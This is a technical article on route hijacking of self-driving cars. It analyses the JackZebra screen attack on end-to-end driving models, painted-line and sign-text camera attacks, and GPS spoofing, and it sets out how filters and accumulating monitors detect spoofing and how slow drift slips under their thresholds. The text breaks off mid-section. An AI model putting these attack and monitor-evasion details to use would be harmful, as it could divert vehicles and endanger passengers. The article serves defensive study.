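# Protecting a self-driving vehicle's route from covert manipulation: cross-checking sensors, monitoring the route, and training against steady bias

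## How a driving agent follows a route, and what it means to protect the route

In a self-driving car, van or truck, software called the driving agent turns sensor readings and a route into steering, throttle and braking. Route integrity means that the vehicle reaches its intended destination by making the intended sequence of turns. Route hijacking is an attack on route integrity in which someone leads the vehicle to a destination of their own choosing while it drives normally, keeping its lane and stopping at red lights.

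Most security research on self-driving vehicles has looked for ways to make them crash, misread a sign or swerve out of a lane. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on the route instead. Its first version, released in February 2026, describes JackZebra, an attack in which a car ahead of the victim shows changing images on a rear-mounted screen. In simulation, the attack brought victims to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. That version ends with three untested suggestions for defence. Research on spoofing, which means sending counterfeit satellite signals so that a receiver computes a false position, is much older, and much of what engineers know about protecting a route comes from it.

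### From the destination to the steering wheel

When a passenger asks a robotaxi for the central station, a route planner runs first. Much like the satellite navigation in an ordinary car, it takes the vehicle's position and the destination and searches a stored map for a way between them. Autoware, an open-source driving system, calls this mission planning. According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, the output is a list of lanes by their ID numbers on the map. The list can include several parallel lanes, because later stages choose among them. ROS Index's *Mission Planner* adds that the planner disregards traffic and roadworks, and that a route stays in force until someone supplies a new goal or new checkpoints. This helps a defender, because the intended route is on record before the car pulls away.

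The part of the agent that decides where to steer usually receives a much simplified version of the route, either a turn command, such as "turn left", or a target point, a coordinate some way ahead that the vehicle should pass through. Researchers test many agents in CARLA, a driving simulator. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of one such test, describes how routes are processed there. A route starts as a few widely spaced points. Software fills in the gaps so that there is a point about every metre, attaches an instruction to each point, and then discards most of them, so the target the agent receives jumps forward by tens of metres at a time.

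SimLingo (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one of the agents that JackZebra hijacked, takes in a camera image, the current speed, and either the next two target points or a command in words. Under the current CARLA rules, those points can lie 200 metres apart, so over long stretches the network has to work out the details from the image. It outputs two series of waypoints, or proposed positions for the car. One series has a position for every quarter of a second, which the agent uses to set its target speed. The other has a position for every metre of road, which it uses to set the steering angle. Two PID controllers (feedback loops that respond to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change) convert these into acceleration and steering. The process repeats with each new image.

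Once the agent has produced its waypoints, no later step checks the route. If something in the image shifts the waypoints slightly to the right, the controllers smoothly steer the car slightly to the right.

### An agent with a map and an agent without one

Autoware's *Architecture 1.0* divides its modular default stack into sensing, map, localisation (working out where the car is), perception, planning, control and the interface to the vehicle. In the default setup of Autoware's *Localization*, the software matches readings from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, to a stored three-dimensional map. A Kalman filter then combines the match with inertial and speed readings, weighting each estimate by its uncertainty. Planning lays a rough path along the lanes of the route, with points about a metre apart, and refines it into a trajectory that usually reaches ten seconds ahead.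 Such a car could take the wrong road only if its position estimate were wrong, somebody changed the route, or the path left the route's lanes.

Waymo, the robotaxi operator, similarly says its cars match detailed maps with live sensor data instead of relying solely on outside sources such as GPS.

An end-to-end model replaces most of this chain with one trained network that maps sensor input to a planned path or to controls. The route becomes one input among several, and how much it affects the output depends on what the network learned. In *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the Transfuser model random or wrong turn commands on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans made from recorded driving scenes. The model's score barely changed, and removing the commands altogether improved it.

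The benchmark is part of the problem. Each NAVSIM scene comes with a single command, the one the human driver carried out, so a network can do well by guessing from the picture what the human did. In *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) took 1,512 junction scenes and gave the models a command for every turn the junction allowed. Hydra-MDP, a strong planner that picks from thousands of candidate paths, ended on the commanded road 69.6% of the time, though it scored 91.4 out of 100 on the same scenes for a combination of collision avoidance, staying on the road surface, progress and comfort. The weakness is at least partly due to training, since Wu and colleagues' own planner ended on the commanded road 87.6% of the time after they trained it on such alternative commands with an explicit reward for doing so.

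Agents that receive target points can make the opposite error. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found that their baseline model in CARLA steered hard toward the target point even when it lay in the next lane with traffic in between. The same pull brought the car back after it had strayed. After the researchers weakened this pull, most kinds of infraction became rarer, but route deviations increased. The pull plausibly gives some resistance to a push off course, though nobody designed it as a security feature. However, the agent needs the car's own position to place a target point relative to the car, so a spoofed position would shift the targets too.

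There was no attacker in any of these experiments. They show how firmly a route holds an agent on an ordinary day.

A system can also combine the two designs. In the 2026 architecture Autoware describes, several generators, possibly including a learned one, propose trajectories, and a selector passes them through a safety gate and ranks them. Mission planning still runs when Autoware's learned planner is switched on, so the driving can be compared with a lane-by-lane route.

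### What the sensors measure, and who can reach them

The error figures in the table come from Autoware's *Localization component design*, which deals with natural faults and leaves tampering aside.

| Source | What it gives | How it errs by itself | How an outsider could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNSS (global navigation satellite systems, such as GPS and Galileo) | Absolute position, to about 10 m, or about 10 cm with real-time correction | Tunnels and buildings block the signals | By radio: jamming or spoofing |
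| Inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes) | Acceleration and rate of turn | A bias that varies with temperature, so position drifts | No outside signal to counterfeit; needs physical interference or access to the vehicle |
| Wheel-speed sensors | Speed and distance travelled | Slippery or bumpy roads | As for inertial sensors |
| Cameras | The look of the road; by tracking features, the car's own movement | Darkness, glare, sudden changes of light, bare surroundings | By anything in view |
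| Lidar matched to a map | Position on the map, to about 10 cm | Open country, motorways and tunnels; snow or new buildings | By objects and laser light |
| Stored map | Where roads, lanes and junctions should be | Goes out of date | Needs access to the map file or its updates |

Inertial and wheel-speed sensors measure only change, so a car must add up their readings from a known starting point to get its position. This method is called dead reckoning, and its small errors accumulate. Each GNSS fix is rough, but the error does not build up with distance. For this reason, cars carry both kinds of sensor, and the oldest defences against spoofing compare them.

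A GNSS error of ten metres is too large for lane keeping, since a lane is three or four metres wide, but route integrity requires less accuracy. If a car goes straight on at a right-angled crossing where it should have turned left, it is 50 metres from the correct road after another 50 metres of driving. Errors at a fork are harder to detect. If the branches separate at 10 degrees, they are less than 9 metres apart after 50 metres, and plain GNSS cannot reliably tell which one the car is on.

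Cameras are the easiest sensors to reach, since the attacker needs no contact with the vehicle and no radio equipment. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) survey demonstrations in which electronic displays produced phantom pedestrians, reflected sunlight made a classifier mistake a 30 km/h sign for an 80, and dirt-like patterns on the road made a lane-centring system steer left. Lidar is nearly as vulnerable. In one attack they describe, false lidar data got past software that fuses lidar and camera data because it was consistent with the camera's view. Agreement between sensors is useful only if the attacker would have to deceive each of them separately.

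A check's usefulness also depends on which fault it was built to catch. Waymo fits its cars with two inertial systems that cross-check each other, and one takes over if the other fails. This protects against a broken sensor, but it wouldn't help against a hijack through the camera, because both units would correctly measure that the car had turned right.

In a hijack of that kind, every position sensor may be working perfectly. The car is on the wrong road, and its GNSS receiver gives the correct coordinates for that road. Spoofing instead gives the car a false position, and the car may then follow its route correctly as if it were there. A check that detects the false position can therefore miss the false picture, and results against one attack do not carry over to the other without an argument for why they should.

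### Safe, in lane and on the wrong road

Collision safety means that the car does not hit anything, and lane keeping means that it stays between the markings. A car can do both and still lack route integrity, which means following the intended route. For example, it may reach a green light where it should turn left and instead follow the vehicle in front straight on. It breaks no traffic rule, and the passenger feels nothing unusual. A car can also stay on its route while leaving its lane, as when it crosses the centre line to get round a parked van.

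The usual checks test for the first two properties. Autoware's planning design includes a validation stage, for which it lists checks on collision, time to collision and comfort, and allows others to be added. A comfortable, collision-free trajectory would pass those three checks even if it went down the wrong street.

Wu and colleagues offer the neatest way of writing the difference down. For a planned path $T$ they define $\text{NAVI}(T)$ as 1 if the last waypoint lies on a lane of the commanded route, and 0 if it does not. With $\text{PDM}(T)$ as the general driving score and $C$ as the set of turns a junction allows, their measure is

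$$\text{CM} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \text{NAVI}(T^c)\cdot \text{PDM}(T^c),$$

where $T^c$ is the path the model plans when it receives command $c$. Because the two terms multiply, a flawless drive onto the wrong road earns nothing. The measure covers one plan of about four seconds, however, and route integrity concerns the whole trip. A car that makes a wrong turn, passes an address of the attacker's choosing and then finds its way to the station has reached its destination without the intended sequence of turns. And the intended sequence can change legitimately, when a road closes or the passenger thinks of an errand, so a defender has to compare the driving with the route currently authorised.

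With present end-to-end models, a wrong turn is also weak evidence of an attack, because an alarm that sounded at every missed turn would mostly be set off by the model's own mistakes. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models on 269 turns in simulators built from real driving recordings, where each decision determines the next camera view. The models passed 36% of the turns on average, and the best passed 68%. The most common failure, which ended 38% to 48% of the failed turns depending on the simulator, was leaving the road or hitting something beside it, which would not serve a hijacker's purpose. But some failures were simply missed turns, which the study counted separately. On one of the three simulators, two of the models failed this way on 20% and 22% of their turns. The route input can also be at fault. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) includes a case in which a model told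 to "go straight" at a Y-shaped junction committed to neither branch and headed for the middle.

### Where the three defences come from

Sun and colleagues define route integrity as a guarantee in the first version of their paper, and argue that protecting it takes more than making each act of perception robust. Their conclusion names three kinds of defence in a single sentence.

Multi-sensor corroboration means checking one source of information against another that the attacker would have to deceive separately. One suggestion is to check vision against inertial sensors, GNSS and map priors. Map priors are what the car expects from its stored map, such as roads, lanes and landmarks, before its sensors detect them. If the camera-driven planner follows a bend to the right but the map shows a straight road, one of them is wrong.

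Their second proposal is to look for anomalies over time in what they call "route-level intent". A natural way to do this is with a route monitor, which compares the turns a vehicle makes with the turns its authorised route requires. The monitor can work without information about how the attacker got in. But it must handle detours and the missed turns that Gao and colleagues counted, and it may give a definite result only after the car has taken the wrong road.

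The remaining proposal changes the driving model. Ordinary training penalises the error in each plan separately, so a small error adds little to the penalty, even if the next hundred plans all contain the same one. Sun and colleagues want training to penalise persistent bias, an error that pushes the same way across many decisions until its effects add up. Small errors do matter at junctions. When Gao and colleagues rotated a car by 4 degrees at the entry to a turn, with no attacker involved, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. But the car was rotated only once, so the result mostly shows how fragile the models are. It doesn't show whether training can teach a network to resist a steady push without also teaching it to resist legitimate corrections.

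A later version of the paper describes an "ability" where the earlier one described a guarantee, and its conclusion names only one defence, multi-sensor corroboration across vision, map priors, GNSS and inertial cues. Sun and colleagues don't explain there why they dropped route monitoring and training against steady bias. They still call for defences that reason over "long-horizon consistency", which could include route monitoring, so the shorter list doesn't mean they rejected either one.

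## How a vehicle can be led to the wrong destination while driving normally

Researchers have used false camera images to hijack simulated self-driving cars, and false positions to mislead human drivers who were following a navigation app.

### A screen on the car ahead

In JackZebra, the attack that Sun and colleagues describe, the lead car carries a screen, which need not look odd because some vehicles already carry one for advertising. The attacker has prepared a set of images in advance, each of which makes the victim's driving agent steer by a certain amount. A rear-facing camera tracks the victim, and software changes the image whenever the victim strays from the path the attacker chose. Because of this feedback, no single image has to work perfectly.

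In one successful run, the victim's route called for a left turn, but the attacker wanted it to go straight. Near the junction, the victim began to drift left, as its route required. The attacker's screen then switched to an image that pushed the victim to the right, and it went straight through on a green light. At red lights and stop signs, the attacker's car stops and blanks the screen so that the victim obeys the signal by itself. The attack resumes when the road is clear, so the push on the steering is intermittent.

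Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker knows a good deal about the victim's driving agent from the car's make and model and from public information. They rule out tampering with the satellite (GNSS) receiver, the other sensors, the road signs or the car's software. The simulated car had a GNSS receiver, inertial sensors and a speedometer, all working properly. The agent received their readings along with the image, but no separate component used them to check whether the car was still on its route.

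### How often it worked

Sun and colleagues tested hijacks on 13 ordinary routes from Bench2Drive, a set of driving tasks for the CARLA simulator. From the start of each route, they drew three hijack routes, with one, two and three junctions. At every junction, the hijack route went a different way from the victim's route. A hijack succeeded if the victim came within a few metres of the attacker's destination before time ran out. The table gives the results from the first version of the paper, where the victim was SimLingo.

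| Junctions | Average length of route | Hijacks that succeeded | Average share of route followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 m | 12 of 13 | 95.4% |
| 2 | 134.6 m | 12 of 13 | 93.7% |
| 3 | 175.4 m | 10 of 13 | 85.1% |

For the three-junction routes in the last row, the paper also reports that victims followed the route for 173.6 metres on average, which would be 99% of the average length. That figure is odd, so the count of successes is safer to use.

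These trips are very short. A trip across a city would involve many more junctions, and the hijack could fail at each one. If every junction carried the same risk of failure as those on the three-junction routes, a hijack across ten junctions would succeed about 42% of the time. This is a rough extrapolation from only 13 routes, but it suggests that 34 out of 39 is a poor guide to longer journeys.

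Sun and colleagues attribute the lower success rate on longer routes to the victim's tendency to head back to its original route. This fits the pull toward target points that Nguyen and colleagues found in their model. However, the drop amounts to two routes, and a longer route also has more places for unrelated failures.

The revised version of the paper, from spring 2026, also tests the attack on a second agent, an end-to-end model called TCP. It reports 34 successes out of 39 against each agent, so the weakness is not unique to SimLingo.

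The two versions give different reasons why the other hijacks failed. The first attributes two of the five failures to software crashes in the simulation, and the other three to a turn sharper than 90 degrees in the attacker's route, which the images could not make the victim take. The revised version attributes the failures to simulator crashes, traffic signals and other traffic, and narrow roads.

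Sharp turns give little protection because, as the first version points out, an attacker can plan a detour around them. Signals and traffic would hinder the attacker more, since they can separate the two cars unpredictably, but they don't reliably stop the attack either. When Sun and colleagues tried one route in light, medium and heavy traffic, the victim followed it to the end every time.

### How normal the driving looked

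Sun and colleagues compared the hijacked cars with the same agent instructed to drive the attacker's routes, to judge whether anyone would notice the hijacking. The hijacked cars drove at least as smoothly. Their paths had an average curvature of 2.89, against 3.47 for the instructed cars, and they reversed their steering about equally often. On each measure of smoothness, the range for hijacked cars fell within the range for instructed cars, so an alarm based on jerky driving would have had very little to detect.

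The figures for hard braking are less informative. They average 44 for the hijacked cars and 97 for the instructed ones, on routes averaging about 126 metres. No car brakes hard 97 separate times in that distance, so the figures are probably counts of simulation steps. Sun and colleagues also attribute the lower number to the car in front, which kept a steady distance from the victim.

Neither group ran a red light in seven encounters. The hijacked cars broke the rules at two of five stop signs, and the instructed cars did so at none. Both times, the hijacked car stopped behind the attacker's car but did not stop again when its own turn came. Human drivers often roll through stop signs too, so a missed stop would be a weak sign of hijacking even if hijacked cars typically did this.

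These tests had no passengers. A passenger who knew the city or had a map open on a phone could have noticed the wrong street, even if the ride was smooth.

### The picture or the car?

Neither version of the paper reports a run in which the lead car drove the attacker's route with its screen blank. This gap matters because a driving agent that has learned to move with traffic might follow another car through a junction even without an image. The comparison with instructed cars can't rule this out, since those cars were following their own directions.

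The weather tests come closest to filling the gap. Sun and colleagues ran one randomly chosen route in more than a dozen combinations of weather and light, and the hijack failed in three of them. Two failures came in heavy rain, at noon and at sunset, when water blurred the image. The third came at a cloudy sunset, when low sun reflected off the back of the attacker's car and changed the colours on the screen. The victim still had a clear view of the car ahead, yet it stopped following the attacker's route. On that route, at least, much of the hijack's effect must have come from the image.

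All three failed runs ended after 55.4% of the route, presumably at the same junction, so the evidence comes from one place. Repeating all 39 routes with a blank screen would show how much of the effect is due to the image. This matters because defences that clean up the camera picture, such as the image filter tested in the revised version, would not correct a tendency to follow the car in front.

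The revised version also includes a physical test with a small car, but it took place indoors and covered only steering. All the evidence that JackZebra can hijack a whole route therefore comes from simulation.

### An earlier hijack with painted lines

The idea of choosing a car's turn through its camera is several years older than JackZebra. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, placed black lines that looked like skid marks or traces of roadworks on the road in an early version of CARLA. They attacked a network trained to imitate human driving, which received a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "left" or "straight". The command stayed correct throughout, as the route does in JackZebra.

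Most of their experiments aimed to cause crashes, but in one set they tried to change which way the car went at a three-way junction. They counted a hijack as successful only if the car went the way the attacker intended without a collision or any other infraction. Five of the six possible changes succeeded at least once. Making a car go straight when it should have turned was easiest, with success rates of 25.9% for cars due to turn right and 23.7% for cars due to turn left. Changing a right turn to a left one worked 1.4% of the time, and no pattern made a car turn left when it should have gone straight.

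These rates appear to be shares of all the patterns tried. If so, the low rates are not very reassuring, because an attacker could test patterns in a simulator and paint only one that had worked there.

Boloor and colleagues also investigated why painted lines affect the network. For an attack that made a car crash on a right-hand bend, they traced which parts of the image influenced the network most. The lines had the most influence, and the network responded to them much as it did to the kerb on a left-hand bend. It apparently treated the lines as the edge of the road, whereas a human driver would have ignored them.

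Painted lines can affect a car only at the junction where they are painted. Once the car has passed that junction, an ordinary route planner can find a new way to the destination. JackZebra's main advance is that the false picture travels with the car and can divert it again at the next junction.

An attack through the camera doesn't need an optimised pattern of shapes. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026) describes CHAI, an attack that uses misleading text on signs. In one test, a sign with the word "Proceed" got a driving model to go through a crossing with pedestrians on it. Causing one dangerous action at a single spot is very different from covertly changing the destination, but the test shows another way for an outsider to influence an agent through its camera.

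### Correct driving from a false position

GPS spoofing falsifies a vehicle's reported position without affecting its camera. *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a visitor driving from New Jersey to the Empire State Building. As the car leaves the Lincoln Tunnel, an attacker shifts its reported position to a nearby street, and the navigation app works out a new route from there. The driver follows each instruction, but because the car is not where the app places it, the turns lead somewhere else.

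A crude version of this attack would fail quickly because the app would soon announce a left turn where there is no road. The attacker has to find a false route whose shape matches real roads, so that each instruction makes sense when the driver hears it. The street layout therefore limits where the attacker can send the victim.

To see how tight this limit is, Zeng and colleagues took 600 real taxi trips, half in Manhattan and half in Boston, and searched the maps for routes an attacker could use. They found at least one for every trip, and 335 per trip on average. Reaching a particular place was harder. The researchers divided the area around each Manhattan trip into squares 500 metres wide. For the median trip, an attacker could lead the vehicle to 70% of the squares within 500 metres of the original route, but only 20% of those within 2 kilometres. Attacks with further shifts along the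 way could reach more destinations.

This part of the study shows how many opportunities for the attack exist on the streets of two dense cities. Zeng and colleagues did not divert any taxis, and they expect the attack to work less well in suburbs and rural areas, which have fewer roads to choose from.

They then tried the attack on the road, after midnight in a quiet suburb, with one researcher driving and another operating the equipment from the back seat. They had official permission and weakened the signal so that it would not reach other cars. The driver strictly followed Google Maps, and on two test routes the car ended up 2.1 and 2.5 kilometres from its original destination. These drives tested whether the false instructions would arrive in time and make sense on real roads, but they could not test whether a victim would become suspicious, because the driver knew about the attack.

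Zeng and colleagues recruited 40 people, 20 in the United States and 20 in China, and told them they were testing driving software. The participants delivered packages in a modified truck-driving game set in Budapest, with Google Maps running on a phone beside the screen. The phone received false positions over a data link instead of by radio. Each person drove the same route up to four times, starting on a rainy night and ending on a clear day, so that the deception became easier to spot. The attacker's route also included a motorway, although the true route used only local roads. Even so, 38 of the 40 went to the wrong destination every time.

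The two who noticed the attack compared the map with their surroundings. Both saw that they were on a motorway while the phone showed a local road. One also spotted a petrol station that was missing from the map, and then checked the street names. Almost everybody noticed that the phone lost its signal for about half a minute when the attack began, but they carried on driving. Most had seen satellite navigation fail before and did not find the loss suspicious.

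The 95% success rate probably overstates the danger to an attentive driver. Participants drove only one route, in a city whose street names meant little to them, and they steered with a keyboard and mouse in a game where mistakes had no consequences. On the other hand, half of them had a background in computer science, and the attacker made little effort to hide the motorway.

Nobody in the study rode in a self-driving car, although Zeng and colleagues name the passengers of such cars as possible victims. The results apply only partly to these cars. A car that relies on GNSS to place itself on its route would be exposed in much the same way as the drivers were. Two of the drivers were alerted only by comparing the map with the view outside, and a car could not do this unless its designers had built in the comparison. A car that locates itself by matching lidar readings to a map depends much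 less on the satellites. However, combining several sensors does not guarantee protection. *Drift with Devil* describes a spoofing attack that defeated position estimates based on combined sensors, using recorded driving data.

Criminals already use GPS spoofing in highway cargo thefts. In October 2026, RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026) highlighted an Ars Technica report on such thefts in the United States. The thefts are evidence that thieves can obtain and use spoofing equipment, but weaker evidence of route hijacking, because a thief might also use spoofing to hide a stolen lorry from its owner.

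### What stays true under each attack

The table below is an inference from how the two attacks work, and no experiment has tested it as a whole. It assumes the attacker uses only one attack at a time and does not alter the stored map or the car's software.

| Signal | False picture, as in JackZebra | False satellite position |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Corrupted where the screen or pattern appears; the rest of the street is real | True |
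| GNSS position | True | False |
| Inertial and wheel-speed readings | True | True |
| Stored map | True | True, but the car looks up the wrong place |
| Turn commands and target points | True, but the agent steers against them | Wrong for the car's real position |
| Path the agent plans | Wrong for the route | Can be right for the reported position |
| Track recorded by GNSS | Shows the car leaving its route | Can show the car following its route |

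Comparing GNSS with the inertial sensors can expose spoofing but not a camera hijack, because GNSS and the sensors both correctly record the wrong turn. Comparing the GNSS track with the planned route reveals a camera hijack once the car is clearly on another road, but it misses skilful spoofing, in which the false track follows the route.

A check that used only the inertial sensors and a route saved before departure would come closest to detecting both attacks. It would detect the wrong turns in a JackZebra hijack, and it would catch spoofing if the false position made the planner choose a different series of turns. But Zeng and colleagues point out that the attacker can move the reported position to another point on the original route, so the app does not need to recalculate. If the next turn from that point is the same, the car can make all the expected turns in the expected order but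 on the wrong streets.

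## Checking satellite position against the vehicle's own motion

If a car's GNSS position moves 30 metres in one second while its wheels cover only 15, one of the two measurements is wrong. Navigation software commonly compares these sources to work out where the car is, so a spoofing check can use numbers the car already computes.

### Predict, compare, correct

The usual method is a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the car's position and of how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose the estimate puts a car 1,000 metres along a straight road. In the next second the wheel sensors measure 15 metres of travel, so the filter predicts a position of 1,015 metres. The GNSS fix is then 1,017 metres. The 2-metre difference between the fix and the prediction is the residual. The filter multiplies the residual by a fraction called the gain and adds the result to its prediction. With a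 gain of 0.1, the new estimate is 1,015.2 metres, which the filter uses to make its next prediction.

A real filter tracks speed, heading and sensor errors as well as position, so it works with vectors and matrices. Let $x_k^-$ be the predicted state at step $k$ and $P_k^-$ the covariance of its error, which describes how far the prediction is likely to be out. Let $z_k$ be the GNSS fix, $R_k$ the covariance of the fix's error, and $H$ the matrix that picks out the quantities a receiver measures. Then

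$$r_k = z_k - Hx_k^-, \qquad S_k = HP_k^-H^{\mathsf T} + R_k,$$

$$K_k = P_k^-H^{\mathsf T}S_k^{-1}, \qquad \hat{x}_k = x_k^- + K_k r_k.$$

Here $r_k$ is the residual, $K_k$ is the gain and $\hat{x}_k$ is the corrected estimate. $S_k$ is the residual's expected covariance when everything is working properly. In the example, the prediction has a variance of 0.1 square metres and the fix has a variance of 0.9 square metres, so $S$ is 1 and the gain is 0.1. A less certain prediction would raise the gain, so GNSS would move the estimate further.

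To decide whether a residual is suspiciously large, the software computes

$$\chi_k^2 = r_k^{\mathsf T}S_k^{-1}r_k.$$

In one dimension this is the square of the number of standard deviations, so the 2-metre residual scores 4. If the errors are Gaussian and the filter's covariances are right, the score follows a chi-squared distribution, from which we can calculate how often a genuine fix will exceed any given limit. *Drift with Devil* gives the usual limit as 3.841, which one genuine fix in 20 exceeds in one dimension. A filter can still work if it discards that many fixes, but an alarm that sounded so often would be useless. A limit of 9, or three standard deviations, gives a false alarm about once in 370 fixes. At one fix per second, that is still about one every six minutes.

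Even this simple test would probably have detected the attack that Zeng and colleagues tried on human drivers, if the phone had been connected to wheel sensors. With the settings above, the half-minute loss of signal before the attack would have raised the residual's standard deviation only from 1 metre to about 1.1 metres, so a jump of 50 metres to another street would have stood out. Even with a 1% error in the distance from the wheel sensors, the predicted position would be off by only 4.5 metres after 30 seconds at 15 metres per second. A car would lose this protection if its software restarted the filter from the first fix after an outage.

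Starting the car raises a similar problem. If the first satellite position is false and the error stays constant, every later change in position still matches the car's measured motion, and the residual stays near zero. Comparing the first fix with the position the car stored when it parked would be a simple remedy, but it wouldn't work if somebody had towed the car in the meantime.

### Why a slow drift passes

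To avoid a jump, an attacker can begin with the true position and let the false one drift away from it. Suppose the false position moves $v$ metres further from the truth at each step, and the motion sensors are perfect. Each step widens the gap between the fix and the prediction by $v$, while each correction closes a fraction $K$ of the gap:

$$r_{k+1} = (1-K)\,r_k + v.$$

The residual stops growing when the two effects balance, at $r = v/K$. With $K = 0.1$ and a drift of 0.05 metres per step, it settles at 0.5 metres. If the noise in the residual has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the alarm line is at 3 metres, and the drift is too small to stand out from the noise. About 0.6% of fixes cross the line, compared with 0.3% on an ordinary drive.

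Meanwhile, the position estimate trails the false position by about half a metre. After ten minutes at one step per second, it is almost 30 metres wrong. The drift also doesn't look unusual as motion, because the settings in this example allow for about 10 centimetres of random error in the measured movement every second.

Adding up the residuals makes the drift visible. Noise goes both ways and partly cancels, whereas the drift always pushes the sum in the same direction. After $n$ steps, the drift has contributed $nv/K$, while the noise has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single residual. On average, the sum reaches three standard deviations when

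$$n = \left(\frac{3K\sigma}{v}\right)^2.$$

| | Drift of 5 cm per step | Drift of 5 mm per step |
|---|---|---|
| Steady residual | 0.5 m | 0.05 m |
| Steps until the sum reaches three standard deviations | 36 | 3,600 |
| Time at one fix per second | 36 seconds | 1 hour |
| False shift added in that time | 1.8 m | 18 m |

These counts begin once the residual has settled. Counted from the first false fix, the faster drift takes about 53 steps, because the residual builds up gradually. The figures are also averages, so an attack has roughly even odds of being above the threshold at that point.

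A drift ten times slower takes a hundred times as long to detect, so the position is ten times further out when the alarm sounds. But shifting the car by 50 metres without triggering the alarm would take an attacker nearly eight hours, longer than most car journeys. An 18-metre error is enough for the car to confuse two branches of a fork or two parallel carriageways, but usually not two parallel streets.

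Real sensors also have steady errors. If a worn tyre makes the wheel sensors misjudge distance by 0.1%, the error at 15 metres per second is 1.5 centimetres every second, three times the slower drift in the table. This would set off the summed alarm in under seven minutes, even without an attack. Designers can have the filter estimate and subtract such errors, but it may then subtract the drift from a slow spoofing attack as if it were sensor error. Alternatively, they can restart the sum at intervals. In this example, a sum restarted every minute would typically miss any drift below about 3.9 centimetres per second, and a drift at that rate adds up to 23 metres in ten minutes.

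### Monitors that accumulate small errors

Aviation researchers have worked out this kind of monitor in most detail. Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2017), in *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position*, add up the chi-squared scores from the start of monitoring:

$$q_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i^{\mathsf T}S_i^{-1}r_i.$$

Squaring removes the sign of each residual, which makes a steady push harder to detect. In the example above, the squared sum would need about 290 steps to detect the faster drift, while the plain sum needs 36. But the squared sum also detects extra jitter in any direction, which a spoofer has trouble avoiding. To send a convincing counterfeit, the spoofer must know where the vehicle is at each moment, and every tracking error ends up in the false signal. The vehicle's inertial sensors measure its real movement, including the effects of every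 gust and steering correction, so their measurements disagree slightly with the false signal at each step.

Tanıl and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated Boeing 747 coming in to land, against the false signal that would do the most damage for the least chance of detection. An attack succeeded if it put the altitude estimate more than 10 metres out without an alarm. A spoofer who tracked the aircraft perfectly had less than a one in ten million chance of success in attacks shorter than 135 seconds. The chance was about six in a million at 140 seconds and became high for longer attacks, because the false signal could then gradually corrupt the filter's calibration of the inertial sensors. But the chance stayed below one in a billion when the spoofer's tracking error exceeded 4 millimetres.

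That sensitivity depends on good equipment. The simulated aircraft measured the phase of the satellites' radio waves to within about a centimetre and used a ground station to correct its position fixes. Its gyroscopes drifted by about a hundredth of a degree per hour, far less than those in ordinary cars. In most of the simulations, the monitor started at the same moment as the attack. Starting the attack later made it easier to detect, but Tanıl and colleagues left the case where the attack starts first for future work.

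A refined version of this monitor detects tracking errors of about 10 centimetres in less than 60 seconds, according to Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*. The result comes from another simulated airliner flight, this time at cruising height. In that simulation, an inertial unit of the grade fitted to cars did almost as well as the aircraft's own, because the monitor needs accuracy only over short periods. This is encouraging for road vehicles, but an airliner at 40,000 feet has a clear view of the sky. In a city street, signals bounce off buildings and cause errors that can last for many seconds, and a monitor has to distinguish these from spoofing. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022), from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a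 detector for road vehicles that also combines radio phase and inertial readings.

An accumulating monitor can run alongside a simpler check that compares the filter's position with one calculated from the inertial sensors alone. The simpler check reacts quickly to a sudden false shift, before the monitor's sum builds up. But the inertial position becomes less accurate over time, so the alarm threshold has to keep rising. Eventually the check misses slow drifts, which the accumulating monitor detects best.

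### A detector tested on car data

*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues, 2025) uses a small neural network to predict how far a car should have moved, based on its speed and heading, and compares this with the movement that GPS reports. The data came from real drives around San Francisco, and the researchers added false positions afterwards.

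DBSCAN is an algorithm that groups points lying close together. The modified version keeps a single group for normal errors and raises an alarm when a new error lies more than five standard deviations from the mean. It is in effect a residual test with a moving threshold. The threshold moves very slowly because it starts from 120,000 clean samples, so each new one barely changes the average. This makes it hard for an attacker to shift the threshold by feeding in slightly false positions, but the detector also adapts little to changing conditions.

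In their gradual attack, Mohammadi and colleagues shifted the position by 1.41 metres per step over 101 steps, about 141 metres in total. They kept the steps below 1.79 metres, the largest error they had seen in clean data, but the detector still flagged all of them. However, each step was 28 times as large as in the faster drift of the worked example. The detector checks each step separately, so a drift whose steps all stay below its threshold will go undetected, however long it continues.

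The figures for the gradual attack also contain a mistake. The reported accuracy is 98.38%, with a sensitivity (the share of attacked samples detected) of 100% and a specificity (the share of clean samples passed) of 99.18%. Accuracy is a weighted average of the other two, so it cannot be lower than both. If the specificity is right, 0.82% of clean samples set off an alarm. At ten comparisons per second, that would be about one false alarm every 12 seconds, unless they came in bunches. A car could not act on such an alarm without further evidence.

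### Why fusing sensors is not itself a defence

*Drift with Devil* tested whether a filter that also uses lidar can resist a false GNSS position. The test used the localisation software of Baidu's Apollo driving system, which fuses GPS, inertial sensors and lidar scans matched to a map. The software's normal error is about 5 centimetres.

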